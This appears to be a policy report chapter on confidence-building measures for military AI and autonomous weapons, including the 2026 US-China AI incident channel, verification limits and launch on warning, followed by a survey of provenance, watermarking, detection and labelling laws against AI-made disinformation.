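Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, American and Soviet naval attachés exchanged reports of incidents, and officers from both navies met every year to discuss them. The agreement didn't limit how many ships either side could have, and it needed no inspectors because the other side's crew would see a captain break the rules. But it could not settle disputes about where ships were allowed to sail. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the right to pass through Soviet territorial waters.

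Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous weapons in a 2021 report for CNAS. In the imagined clash between North and South in a disputed strait, the shooting began after a southern drone pointed its targeting radar at a northern one, whose software classified this as an attack. If such an agreement had banned this use of radar in peacetime, much like the 1972 ban on aiming guns, it would have removed the cause of the shooting.

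Such rules are harder to write for software than for captains. A captain can judge what "far enough away" means in fog or a crowded channel, but a programmer has to give the drone a distance in metres and tell it what to do when its navigation fails. Publishing the distance also creates a risk, because a rival that knows a drone always turns away at 500 metres can drive it out of any area by moving closer. States could reduce this risk by announcing what their drones will never do in peacetime while keeping their responses to an attack secret.

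### Notices, markings and no-go areas

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. A state could similarly announce the date and area of a drone-swarm exercise. Such notice helps only if it reaches the people watching the sensors. Norway told Russia weeks in advance about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and activated his nuclear briefcase.

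Ships already show lights when they cannot manoeuvre freely, and autonomous vehicles could similarly carry a marking or broadcast a signal to show that they are autonomous. A crew that saw it would know not to interpret radio silence as hostility. The marking could also make a vessel a more tempting target by revealing that nobody is on board. In December 2016 a Chinese crew seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, although China returned it within a week. Some drones can also switch between remote and autonomous control in flight, so a painted marking may not match how they are being controlled.

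States could also keep autonomous vehicles away from each other's nuclear forces. India and Pakistan set a partial precedent in 1988 by agreeing not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and under that agreement they have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992. A no-go area is practical around a submarine port, a missile silo or an early-warning radar, because rivals already know where these are. It is much less practical for submarines on patrol or mobile missiles, because announcing the area would help an enemy find them.

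Sharing test methods reveals less than sharing test results. Two rivals could agree, for example, that any language model advising a headquarters must be tested on the same question worded many different ways, without telling each other how their models scored. Better testing would also improve the rival's weapons, but a state threatened by a neighbour's autonomous weapons usually has more to fear from their firing by mistake than from their being slightly more reliable.

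### Automatic pauses

Daryl Kimball proposes firebreaks that hold back an automated action until a person clears it. Whether armed forces could accept them depends on which actions they block. If a firebreak shut down every weapon, an enemy could trigger it with a few decoys and then attack. A safer design would leave defences against incoming missiles running and block only attacks on a new kind of target.

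In the strait, the loss of the first drone could have triggered such a pause. The drones would still have been free to fight each other, but North's shore battery could not have fired until an officer cleared it.

### The channel between China and the United States

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their accounts agree on the substance but differ in wording. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet again by November. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls them a dialogue on artificial intelligence and puts the next round in November.

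InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House wants the channel between the US and China to help calm serious AI incidents, but did not say when it would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to disclose.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* filled in some of the gaps. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said a likely trigger would be an AI agent that enters websites or other online systems in either country without permission. He expects three things to be necessary before the channel can work:

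1. Each government requires its own AI companies to report serious incidents.
2. The two governments agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.
3. Each side assigns technical staff to send and assess the messages.

Kyle Chan of Brookings would reserve the channel for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. If the threshold for using the channel is too low, routine reports will bury the important one, and if it is too high, a government may learn of an intrusion from its own investigators and assume the worst.

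The channel may also connect the wrong officials for handling a military accident. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first AI dialogue took place in September as part of the two countries' trade talks. A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, says US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it. Trade officials can discuss how companies test their models, but a navy whose drone has just fired on a foreign ship needs to reach the other navy.

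On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent describes an understanding that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes vaguer wording from Xinhua, in which Xi proposed that the two countries work together to keep AI under human control.

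VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the Shenzhen talks contains the understanding. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it would work. Bessent's description also leaves the scope unclear. A rule for any military decision made by AI would cover a drone that fires a single missile, but a ban limited to major military actions probably would not.

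According to the Taiwanese report, the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the AI dialogue. Three days before that date, the Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as planned and suggested discussing what developers must do before releasing a system. Whether the two sides met on the 27th is unconfirmed. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen did not replace the meeting, since officials still had to settle the details of the channel.

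Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that there are still no concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Working through a few such scenarios together would be a useful task for the dialogue and would take few resources. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a SIPRI report, recommends a similar exercise in which nuclear-armed states tell each other exactly which features of AI systems they find destabilising. It also advises starting with easy goals, because early results would show that governments are still interested.

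### Messages that a leader can trust

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, messages between Moscow and Washington took hours to arrive. The hotline that the two governments set up in 1963 carried typed text instead of speech, partly to avoid misunderstandings and to give leaders time to think. Now that software can imitate a president's voice and face, text has another advantage, because the receiver can't rely on a familiar voice and has to verify the sender properly.

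A digital signature can provide that check:

1. In calm times, each government creates two linked numbers. It keeps one, the private key, secret and hands the other, the public key, to its rival in person.
2. The sender's device uses the private key to compute a signature from the exact text of the message.
3. The receiver's device uses the public key to test whether the signature fits the text. If anyone has changed a word, the test fails.

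A forger with a perfect copy of a minister's voice still could not produce a valid digital signature without the private key. The message also needs a time and a serial number, or an attacker could record a genuine message and resend it during a later crisis.

A digital signature shows which key produced a message, but not whether the message is true or whether the sender had authority to send it. Somebody could steal the device that holds the key or seize it in a coup. A second official, ideally one the other side has met, could therefore confirm important messages over a separate line. Condoleezza Rice exposed the hoax call to Pakistan's president in roughly this way in 2008, by phoning the real Indian minister.

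The link also has to survive the crisis. A war that damages satellites, cables and power supplies may cut off the leaders who most need to talk, so a good system has several independent routes and devices simple enough to run on a battery. The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, has proposed such a system, CATALINK, which would connect several nuclear powers and keep working when ordinary networks fail.

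Even a reliable crisis link is useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Governments sometimes stay silent to show anger or because officials don't yet know what their leader wants to say. An incident channel would be more dependable if duty officers had standing permission to confirm basic facts, such as whether a drone was acting under orders.

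AI can also make a crisis harder to resolve once the two sides are talking. Fujimoto and Benz cite Chris Meserole, who argues that it would be exceedingly hard to calm a crisis if one side mistook the other's military AI accident for an attack. Governments normally clear up such misunderstandings by showing each other evidence until they agree on what happened. If engineers cannot explain why a system fired, their government can apologize but cannot assure the other side that it won't fire again. Its most convincing response is then to withdraw that type of weapon from the area in view of the other side.

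### Why military AI is hard to inspect

Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the SS-25, which was still legal. The two looked the same from outside but carried different warheads. According to Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons that the warheads gave off. Experts from both countries could check the result against the same standard. No instrument can similarly show whether a weapon's software will behave dangerously. Researchers are studying the inner workings of AI models to learn how they reach their answers, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept.

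Software is also easy to change. Suppose a state has 1,000 drones, 50 of which run forbidden software, and inspectors examine 30 at random. They have about a 79% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79). That would be a useful result for missiles, because replacing a warhead takes time and special equipment. But a drone's owner can install the legal version before the inspectors arrive and restore the forbidden one after they leave.

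A thorough inspection may reveal too much. An inspector who reads the code that identifies targets learns how to fool it, perhaps with a certain pattern of paint. Critics of arms control argue that exposing such weaknesses can make war more likely, because a rival may exploit them. But an inspector who finds a language model at a headquarters learns little about how it is used, since the same model can summarise medical records or draft a list of targets.

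Fujimoto and Benz compare verifying military AI with verifying compliance with the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification system. Like AI, biological research involves many private companies, spreads easily and has both civilian and military uses. They expect AI to be even harder to verify. Political conditions are also unfavorable. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, so the two countries no longer have an agreement to inspect even missiles, which can be counted.

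No single method of checking covers everything:

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting procedures | Whether a command has the staff and equipment for human approval, and uses them in an exercise | Whether officers would still do so in a war |
| Auditing software and records | How one version behaves in tests, or what a system recorded during an incident | Whether weapons in the field run that version, or whether the records are complete |
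| Observing deployments | How many vehicles there are, where they go and how they act near other forces | Whether a person or a program chose a target |
| Tracking computing hardware | Where someone could train a very large model | What the model is for, or what small models can do |

Fujimoto and Benz favour monitoring computing power because inspectors can count it. They would do this only for military AI, where they suspect that computing power is more closely linked to specific dangers than it is elsewhere, a hypothesis they say still needs research. The Russian drones in Ukraine are evidence against it, since wrecks of the type that hit Zaporizhzhia contained minicomputers small enough to fit inside a cheap aircraft. Tracking hardware would work better for the largest language models, but companies also train those for civilian customers.

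They also claim that no arms control agreement could realistically work if armed forces used today's language models to make decisions, because nobody can verify that a model won't escalate. This is a good argument against an agreement about how a model reasons, but a much weaker one against an agreement about what weapons do. A navy can detect a drone entering a forbidden area or switching on a targeting radar without knowing anything about its software, just as sailors in the 1970s could see a gun pointing at them.

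### Do unverifiable limits bind only the honest?

Opponents of such limits say that an honest state would obey them while its rival cheated and gained an advantage. Democracies may be at the greatest disadvantage because their journalists and legislators are likely to expose violations that a closed government could hide.

Some military limits are too dangerous to accept without a way to detect cheating in time to respond. If two states each promised to build no more than 1,000 attack drones and one secretly built 10,000, the other could lose a war. The same could happen if both promised to switch off all autonomous defences in a crisis and only one did.

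Other restraints are worth keeping even if the rival ignores them, because they protect a state from its own mistakes. Suppose North's and South's shore batteries are equally likely to start an accidental clash by firing on a crewed ship. If only North requires a human order for such an attack, it still prevents about half of these clashes.

Biological weapons offer a historical test of unilateral restraint. In 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up America's offensive programme without waiting for a treaty. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention but secretly expanded its own programme. The United States lost little, because it could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons, while anthrax from a Soviet military plant killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. The comparison with military AI is limited because American generals had never relied heavily on biological weapons, whereas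 many armies already depend on AI for intelligence and targeting.

A state may even want its enemy's forces to stay under human control. Fujimoto and Benz point out that each side could insist on this because it fears a fully autonomous system more than it distrusts foreign officers. This gives both sides a reason to share safety methods even when neither expects the other to be honest about much else.

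### Ending launch on warning

Some of the most useful measures don't involve AI. A state that gives up launch on warning, and instead waits to confirm nuclear explosions before retaliating, is far less likely to launch because of a false alarm, whether the mistake comes from a satellite, an officer or an AI program.

Suppose, for illustration, that a serious false warning reaches a leader once every 20 years and has a 2% chance of leading to a launch. The yearly risk is 0.1% (0.05 × 0.02). If a policy of waiting cut the chance of a launch to 0.2% per warning, the yearly risk would fall to 0.01%. Even if AI then tripled the number of false warnings, the yearly risk would be 0.03%, less than a third of the original risk.

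The United States could adopt such a policy more safely than most states. One of its missile submarines carries roughly 90 warheads, and several are normally at sea, so if it waited, it might lose its land-based missiles but could still retaliate. In 2013 the Obama administration told the Pentagon to look for ways to rely less on launching under attack, though it kept the option. Defenders of the option argue that it makes a first strike pointless, because an attacker cannot count on destroying missiles that may already have left their silos.

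A promise to wait is also impossible to verify, since the missiles would look the same either way. Storing warheads away from their missiles would be visible and would lengthen the time before a launch. But in a crisis, one side might see the other reattaching its warheads and feel that it had to strike first. A change in plans and training avoids that risk, and it benefits a state with secure submarines even if its rival changes nothing.

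In 1994 the American and Russian presidents agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other's countries. The United States aimed its missiles at the open ocean instead, so that an accidental launch would probably kill nobody. Crews could quickly restore the old targets, and neither side could verify that the other had complied, but the change cost almost nothing. In 2000 the two countries agreed to a more ambitious plan, a joint centre in Moscow for sharing data on missile launches. It could have helped expose false alarms, but they never opened it.

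A state with a small or exposed arsenal can safely wait during a crisis only if its forces can survive an attack. Its rivals can help those forces survive by keeping autonomous vehicles away from its submarine ports and missile bases.

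## Measures against AI-made disinformation

Rival governments can exchange signing keys before a crisis, but someone who sees a video of a burning warship on social media has no such arrangement with whoever posted it. Some defences therefore try to mark or recognise the file. When those fail, other measures are needed to stop the accounts that spread the file or prepare the people who see it.

### Signed records of where a file came from

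The best-known marking scheme comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Meta and Microsoft. A camera or image generator attaches a record of what made the file, when, and what edits followed. It then signs the record together with a number computed from the image. If anyone changes the image or the record, the signature should no longer match.

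*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), points out that a valid provenance record doesn't make the content true. A photograph of a staged explosion, for example, can have a valid signature.

These records also rarely survive copying. Screenshots and most uploads remove them, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats a record's presence as evidence but its absence as inconclusive. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that right-clicking to save a clip from OpenAI's video generator Sora removed its record. The AI Incident Database reproduces a *Washington Post* report on a test in which a reporter posted a Sora clip to eight platforms. None kept the record, and only YouTube gave any indication that the clip was AI-made.

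According to *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026), a checker can discourage people from removing a video's provenance record only by treating a missing record as suspicious. But most phones don't sign their videos, so this would cast doubt on nearly all genuine footage from a war and make it easier for liars to dismiss real evidence as fake (the "liar's dividend").

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz et al., 2026) found that the C2PA scheme doesn't meet its own security goals. In one case, a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, but months later one approved checker still accepted the signature while another rejected it. The researchers also changed the GPS location in a photo from a Google phone, and an approved checker didn't detect the change. This is worrying for anyone using such photos to follow a war.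 The paper advises against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence until its designers fix these faults.

Young and colleagues are more hopeful, though Microsoft co-founded the coalition. They recommend keeping a copy of the record online and hiding its reference number in the image as a watermark. If a platform strips the attached record, a checker can use the number to find the copy.

### Watermarks

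An invisible watermark is a slight change to an image, sound or text that a matching decoder can detect. Because the mark is part of the content, it can survive copying that removes an attached record. Google's version, SynthID, had marked over 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID*, and OpenAI and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs had adopted it.

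There is some evidence that SynthID watermarks survive on social media. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) used OpenAI's checker on images posted on X. The checker found no SynthID marks in images made without AI, or in AI images posted from 21 to 24 April 2026, but it found them in 36 of the 55 AI images posted over the next four days. The other 19 may have lost their marks or never had them, since OpenAI was only starting to use SynthID.

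Text is harder to mark, especially when it is short. A program can give each possible next word a secret score based on the words before it, and nudge the model towards high-scoring words. Suppose every word scores 0 or 1, and 60% of the model's words score 1 instead of the usual 50%. A 200-word article would then contain about 120 words that score 1, and ordinary text of that length has at least that many only about 0.3% of the time. A 20-word post would contain about 12, and ordinary text has at least that many about 25% of the time.

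Google tested its text watermark on about 20 million live responses from its Gemini chatbot and found no significant drop in users' ratings, according to *Watermarking* (2026). But editing or paraphrasing the text weakens the watermark, and a propagandist can use a second model to do the paraphrasing.

Each company's checker also recognises only content made with that company's products. The European Broadcasting Union notes this limitation in Google's and OpenAI's checkers. If neither gives a result, a journalist still cannot tell whether the content came from one of the hundreds of other generators.

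Accurate detection of AI-made images can also be used to mislead people. Young and colleagues describe how someone could use an AI generator to make a near copy of a genuine photograph, then publicise a checker's correct verdict that the copy is AI-made. People who don't compare the two images may conclude that the original is fake.

### Detectors outside the laboratory

Detectors look for statistical traces that generators leave by accident, so they don't depend on anyone's cooperation. They perform much worse outside the laboratory. One detector listed in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) scores about 99% on laboratory collections but 80 to 81% on fakes from the internet, on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

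*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from real political incidents. The best commercial image tool was right 93.5% of the time, and the best of three commercial video tools was right 77.3% of the time. About 82% of the videos were fake, so a tool that labelled every video fake would have been more accurate than any of the three.

Reposting makes AI-generated video even harder to detect, because each platform compresses the file and removes faint traces of generation. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, made over 16,000 fake clips from the opening frames of real footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies. AI models trained to recognise such videos detected an average of 46.0% of the fakes, but only 1.4% after simulated reposting.

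*Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan et al., 2026) tested 18 detectors on 10,000 compressed videos, some of them from wars. With each detector set to wrongly flag 1% of real videos, none caught more than 15% of the fakes. At those rates, a detector checking 1,000 reposted clips, half of them fake, would catch at most 75 fakes, miss at least 425 and wrongly flag five real clips. The 225 people who judged a sample of the videos did no better than they would have by calling every clip fake.

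These researchers tested detectors that anyone can download. Young and colleagues estimate that private detectors may be about 95% accurate when the generator is known and nobody is trying to evade detection. In a war, neither condition is likely to hold. Content from new generators is also getting harder to detect. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) reports that the best detector available at a generator's release was 99.5% accurate for generators from 2022 and 76% accurate for those from 2026.

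### Why marks don't bind people who run open models

Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer. The code that adds a watermark or signed record to an image is often separate from the model, so the user can delete it. Some developers train the model to produce the watermark itself, but further training can weaken the watermark. No company has a log that links the image to a customer, because the user never opened an account.

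A law can forbid websites to offer AI generators that don't mark their output as AI-made, as California's will from January 2027. But it can't remove copies that people have already downloaded, and it is hard to enforce against websites in other countries. A state's propaganda agency can also build its own generator.

Marking AI output is still useful against careless operators who use commercial models. A news agency can also sign its own footage, whatever its opponents do. But the absence of an AI mark is never good evidence that a video is real.

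### Labels, platforms and coordinated accounts

Accurate marks on AI-made content help viewers only if platforms display them. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist posted more than 200 AI-made images and videos to five platforms in early 2026 without trying to disguise them. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. The results were still an improvement on Indicator's audit the previous October, which found labels on only 169 of 516 posts.

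AI-made content goes unrecognised partly because platforms look for different marks. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* reports that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's generator that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed, because those three did not read the field where Meta records AI use. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) describes an unlabelled TikTok video that seemed to show Donald Trump berating his cabinet. More than three million people saw it within days.

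The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess how their services could harm elections, public debate or public security, and to reduce those risks. It does not make false statements illegal. Fines for breaking the act can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick that had once shown a verified identity.

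Platforms can also look for coordination, which doesn't require them to judge whether a post is true. If two unrelated accounts each post once at a random minute of a 16-hour day, they will post within a minute of each other about 0.2% of the time. If two accounts do so five days in a row, one person probably controls both. Shared devices, payment details and web links are also signs of coordination, even if AI words every post differently.

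Searches for accounts that act at the same time can wrongly flag football fans or protesters as a covert network, because real people also react to the same event at the same moment. A patient operator can avoid detection by adding random delays and using separate devices. When AI developers ban an operator, they can give the operator's email addresses and web domains to social media platforms, which helps to find the rest of the network. The banned operator can still switch to an open model.

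### Proving that an account belongs to a person

In a 2024 paper, Steven Adler and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials", which would let people prove they are human without giving their names:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a real person who does not already have a credential.
2. The person's phone stores the credential.
3. When the person joins a platform, the phone proves that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The platform receives a code that works only there, so it can limit each person to a few accounts but can't match them with accounts elsewhere.

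An operator who wanted 1,000 accounts would then need the credentials of hundreds of people, which would make the operation harder but not prevent it. If people rented out their credentials for $20 each, 1,000 credentials would cost $20,000, which a state could easily pay. A real person could also let an AI agent write all of their posts.

The main risk is to privacy. The issuer knows who has applied, and an authoritarian government could refuse credentials to its critics or demand a design that reveals their names. World, a private issuer co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, gives credentials to people who let it scan their irises. Spain's data protection agency ordered it in 2024 to stop collecting such data, and a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the data it had collected in Kenya.

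### Warnings, corrections and debunking chatbots

Prebunking teaches people about manipulation before they meet it. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues tested this in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022) with short videos about tricks such as scapegoating. They showed some of the videos as adverts on YouTube and gave about 22,000 users a test question within a day. Those who had seen a video were about 5 percentage points better at recognising the trick. The adverts were cheap, but the gain was small, and people who recognise a trick may still share it. In later experiments by Rakoen Maertens and colleagues, the effects of text and video lessons could last a month, and reminders made them last longer.

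In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021), Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Britain, Nigeria and South Africa. On average, the fact-checks made readers' beliefs more accurate by 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

A 2025 study of X's Community Notes, led by Isaac Slaughter, found that a corrective note cut further reposts of a misleading post by nearly half. But it reduced total reposts over the post's life by only about 12%, because most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared.

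Chatbots can correct false beliefs as well as spread them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to talk them out of it. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. Most of AI's persuasive effect faded in some other experiments, which followed people for longer.

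Outside a trial, committed believers can close the chat window. The method is also better suited to old conspiracy theories, about which there is plenty of evidence, than to an explosion that happened 20 minutes ago. During the conflict in the Middle East in June 2025, users asked X's chatbot Grok about AI-made videos of missile strikes. It gave wrong or contradictory answers about the same clip, according to *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*. The three most popular fakes had more than 100 million views in total.

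### What labelling laws require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI generators must add a machine-readable mark to synthetic text, images, audio and video. People and organisations that use the generators must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’ to help label content* (2026) notes an exemption for material under human review or editorial control.

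The EU's AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems but not these duties, as the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The one exception is that generators already on the market before 2 August got until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to the compliance website ComplianceHub. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, and nobody has to label content published before the rules applied, according to the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL.

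In June the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code with practical steps for meeting the AI Act's marking and labelling duties. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't apply to an army that makes deepfakes with its own generator.

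China's rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require AI-made content to carry a visible or audible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users about content that they suspect is AI-made. Nobody may remove or forge the labels. An AI provider may supply a file without the visible or audible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility, but the provider must keep a record for at least six months. The rules make it easier to trace a file to its maker, which helps against fraud but also helps a government that punishes dissent.

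The United States has no general federal law requiring labels on AI-made content. California requires large AI developers to put hidden marks in their output from August 2026, and large platforms to display the information in such marks from 2027. The marks must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where technically feasible. Young and colleagues object that no current method can achieve this against a skilled attacker.

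More than two dozen US states also have laws on deepfakes in elections, but courts have struck some of them down. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a California law requiring platforms to remove deceptive altered content during elections, and later posted AI images of his opponents. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down that law because a federal statute protects platforms from liability for what users post. He also struck down a second law, which banned people from distributing such content, because it violated the First Amendment.

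### The American offices that closed

While states were passing such laws, the federal government dismantled the teams that tracked foreign influence operations. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, saying this would free resources and reduce the risk of politicised prosecutions. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed his department's counter-disinformation office, which he accused of spending millions of dollars to silence Americans. In August the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced the end of the Foreign Malign Influence Center as a separate body. She called it redundant and said the previous administration had used it to justify censorship.

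Critics, including Democratic senators and former officials, replied that these offices studied foreign governments and had no power to remove anyone's posts. They pointed to cases such as a fake video from October 2024 that seemed to show someone destroying ballots for Trump in Pennsylvania. Local officials quickly said it was fake, and federal agencies publicly blamed Russia the next day. Only an intelligence agency is likely to know who made such a video, even when local officials can tell that the ballots are fake.

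An office that tells platforms about foreign accounts can also pressure them to remove Americans' posts. In 2024 the Supreme Court threw out a case about such pressure because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials caused their harm, so it did not decide whether the officials' contacts with platforms were lawful. But the government could have banned requests to remove Americans' posts and still kept the analysts who trace foreign operations.

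### The free-speech objection

Anyone with the power to remove falsehoods will sometimes remove true or reasonable claims. In February 2021 Facebook began to remove posts claiming that the COVID-19 virus was man-made. It stopped removing them in May, while the US government was investigating whether the virus had come from a laboratory. Such mistakes are more likely early in a war, when even governments don't know what has happened. Satire is also at risk, because software and nervous moderators may mistake it for disinformation.

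The objection has become a diplomatic dispute. In December 2025 the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country, and accused him of pressing American platforms to censor. European governments replied that they had the right to regulate companies operating in Europe.

Removing posts for being false is much harder to justify than removing accounts for pretending to be someone else. A platform that closes 1,000 accounts run by one agency doesn't have to decide whether their opinions are right, and the people behind them can still speak under their own names. Labels fall in between because they leave the post up, but a law that requires a large warning across a parody may ruin the joke. Requiring proof of personhood can burden speech more than labels or account removals, because people in danger may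 stay silent if they fear being identified.

### Why few of these rules suit a military crisis

AI-made disinformation is easier to regulate in elections and fraud than in war. Elections have fixed dates and known candidates, and legislators have a personal interest in not being impersonated. A 2019 Texas law, for example, applies to deepfake videos in the 30 days before an election. Fraud victims can show how much money they lost. In both cases, a court can punish the offender months later and perhaps deter others.

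A military crisis can begin on any day, and the forger may work for a foreign government that no court can reach. A fine imposed a year later would come too late if the fake had helped to start a war. The people in danger may also live outside the country whose regulators oversee the platform.

The Digital Services Act has a crisis procedure, added after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. If there is a serious threat to public security or public health, the Commission can require the largest platforms to take special measures for up to three months. But a board of national regulators must first recommend it, and the platforms then have to assess how their services contribute to the threat. Because these steps take time, the procedure could help during a long war but probably not in its first hours.

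To work within hours, a measure must be prepared in advance and must not depend on deciding what is true. In April 2020 WhatsApp limited users to forwarding a much-forwarded message to one chat at a time, and reported a 70% drop in the spread of such messages. A platform could prepare a similar limit for a crisis and switch it on within minutes. The limit would slow unmarked fakes from open models as much as marked ones. It would also slow genuine warnings about where to shelter, so emergency services would need an exemption.
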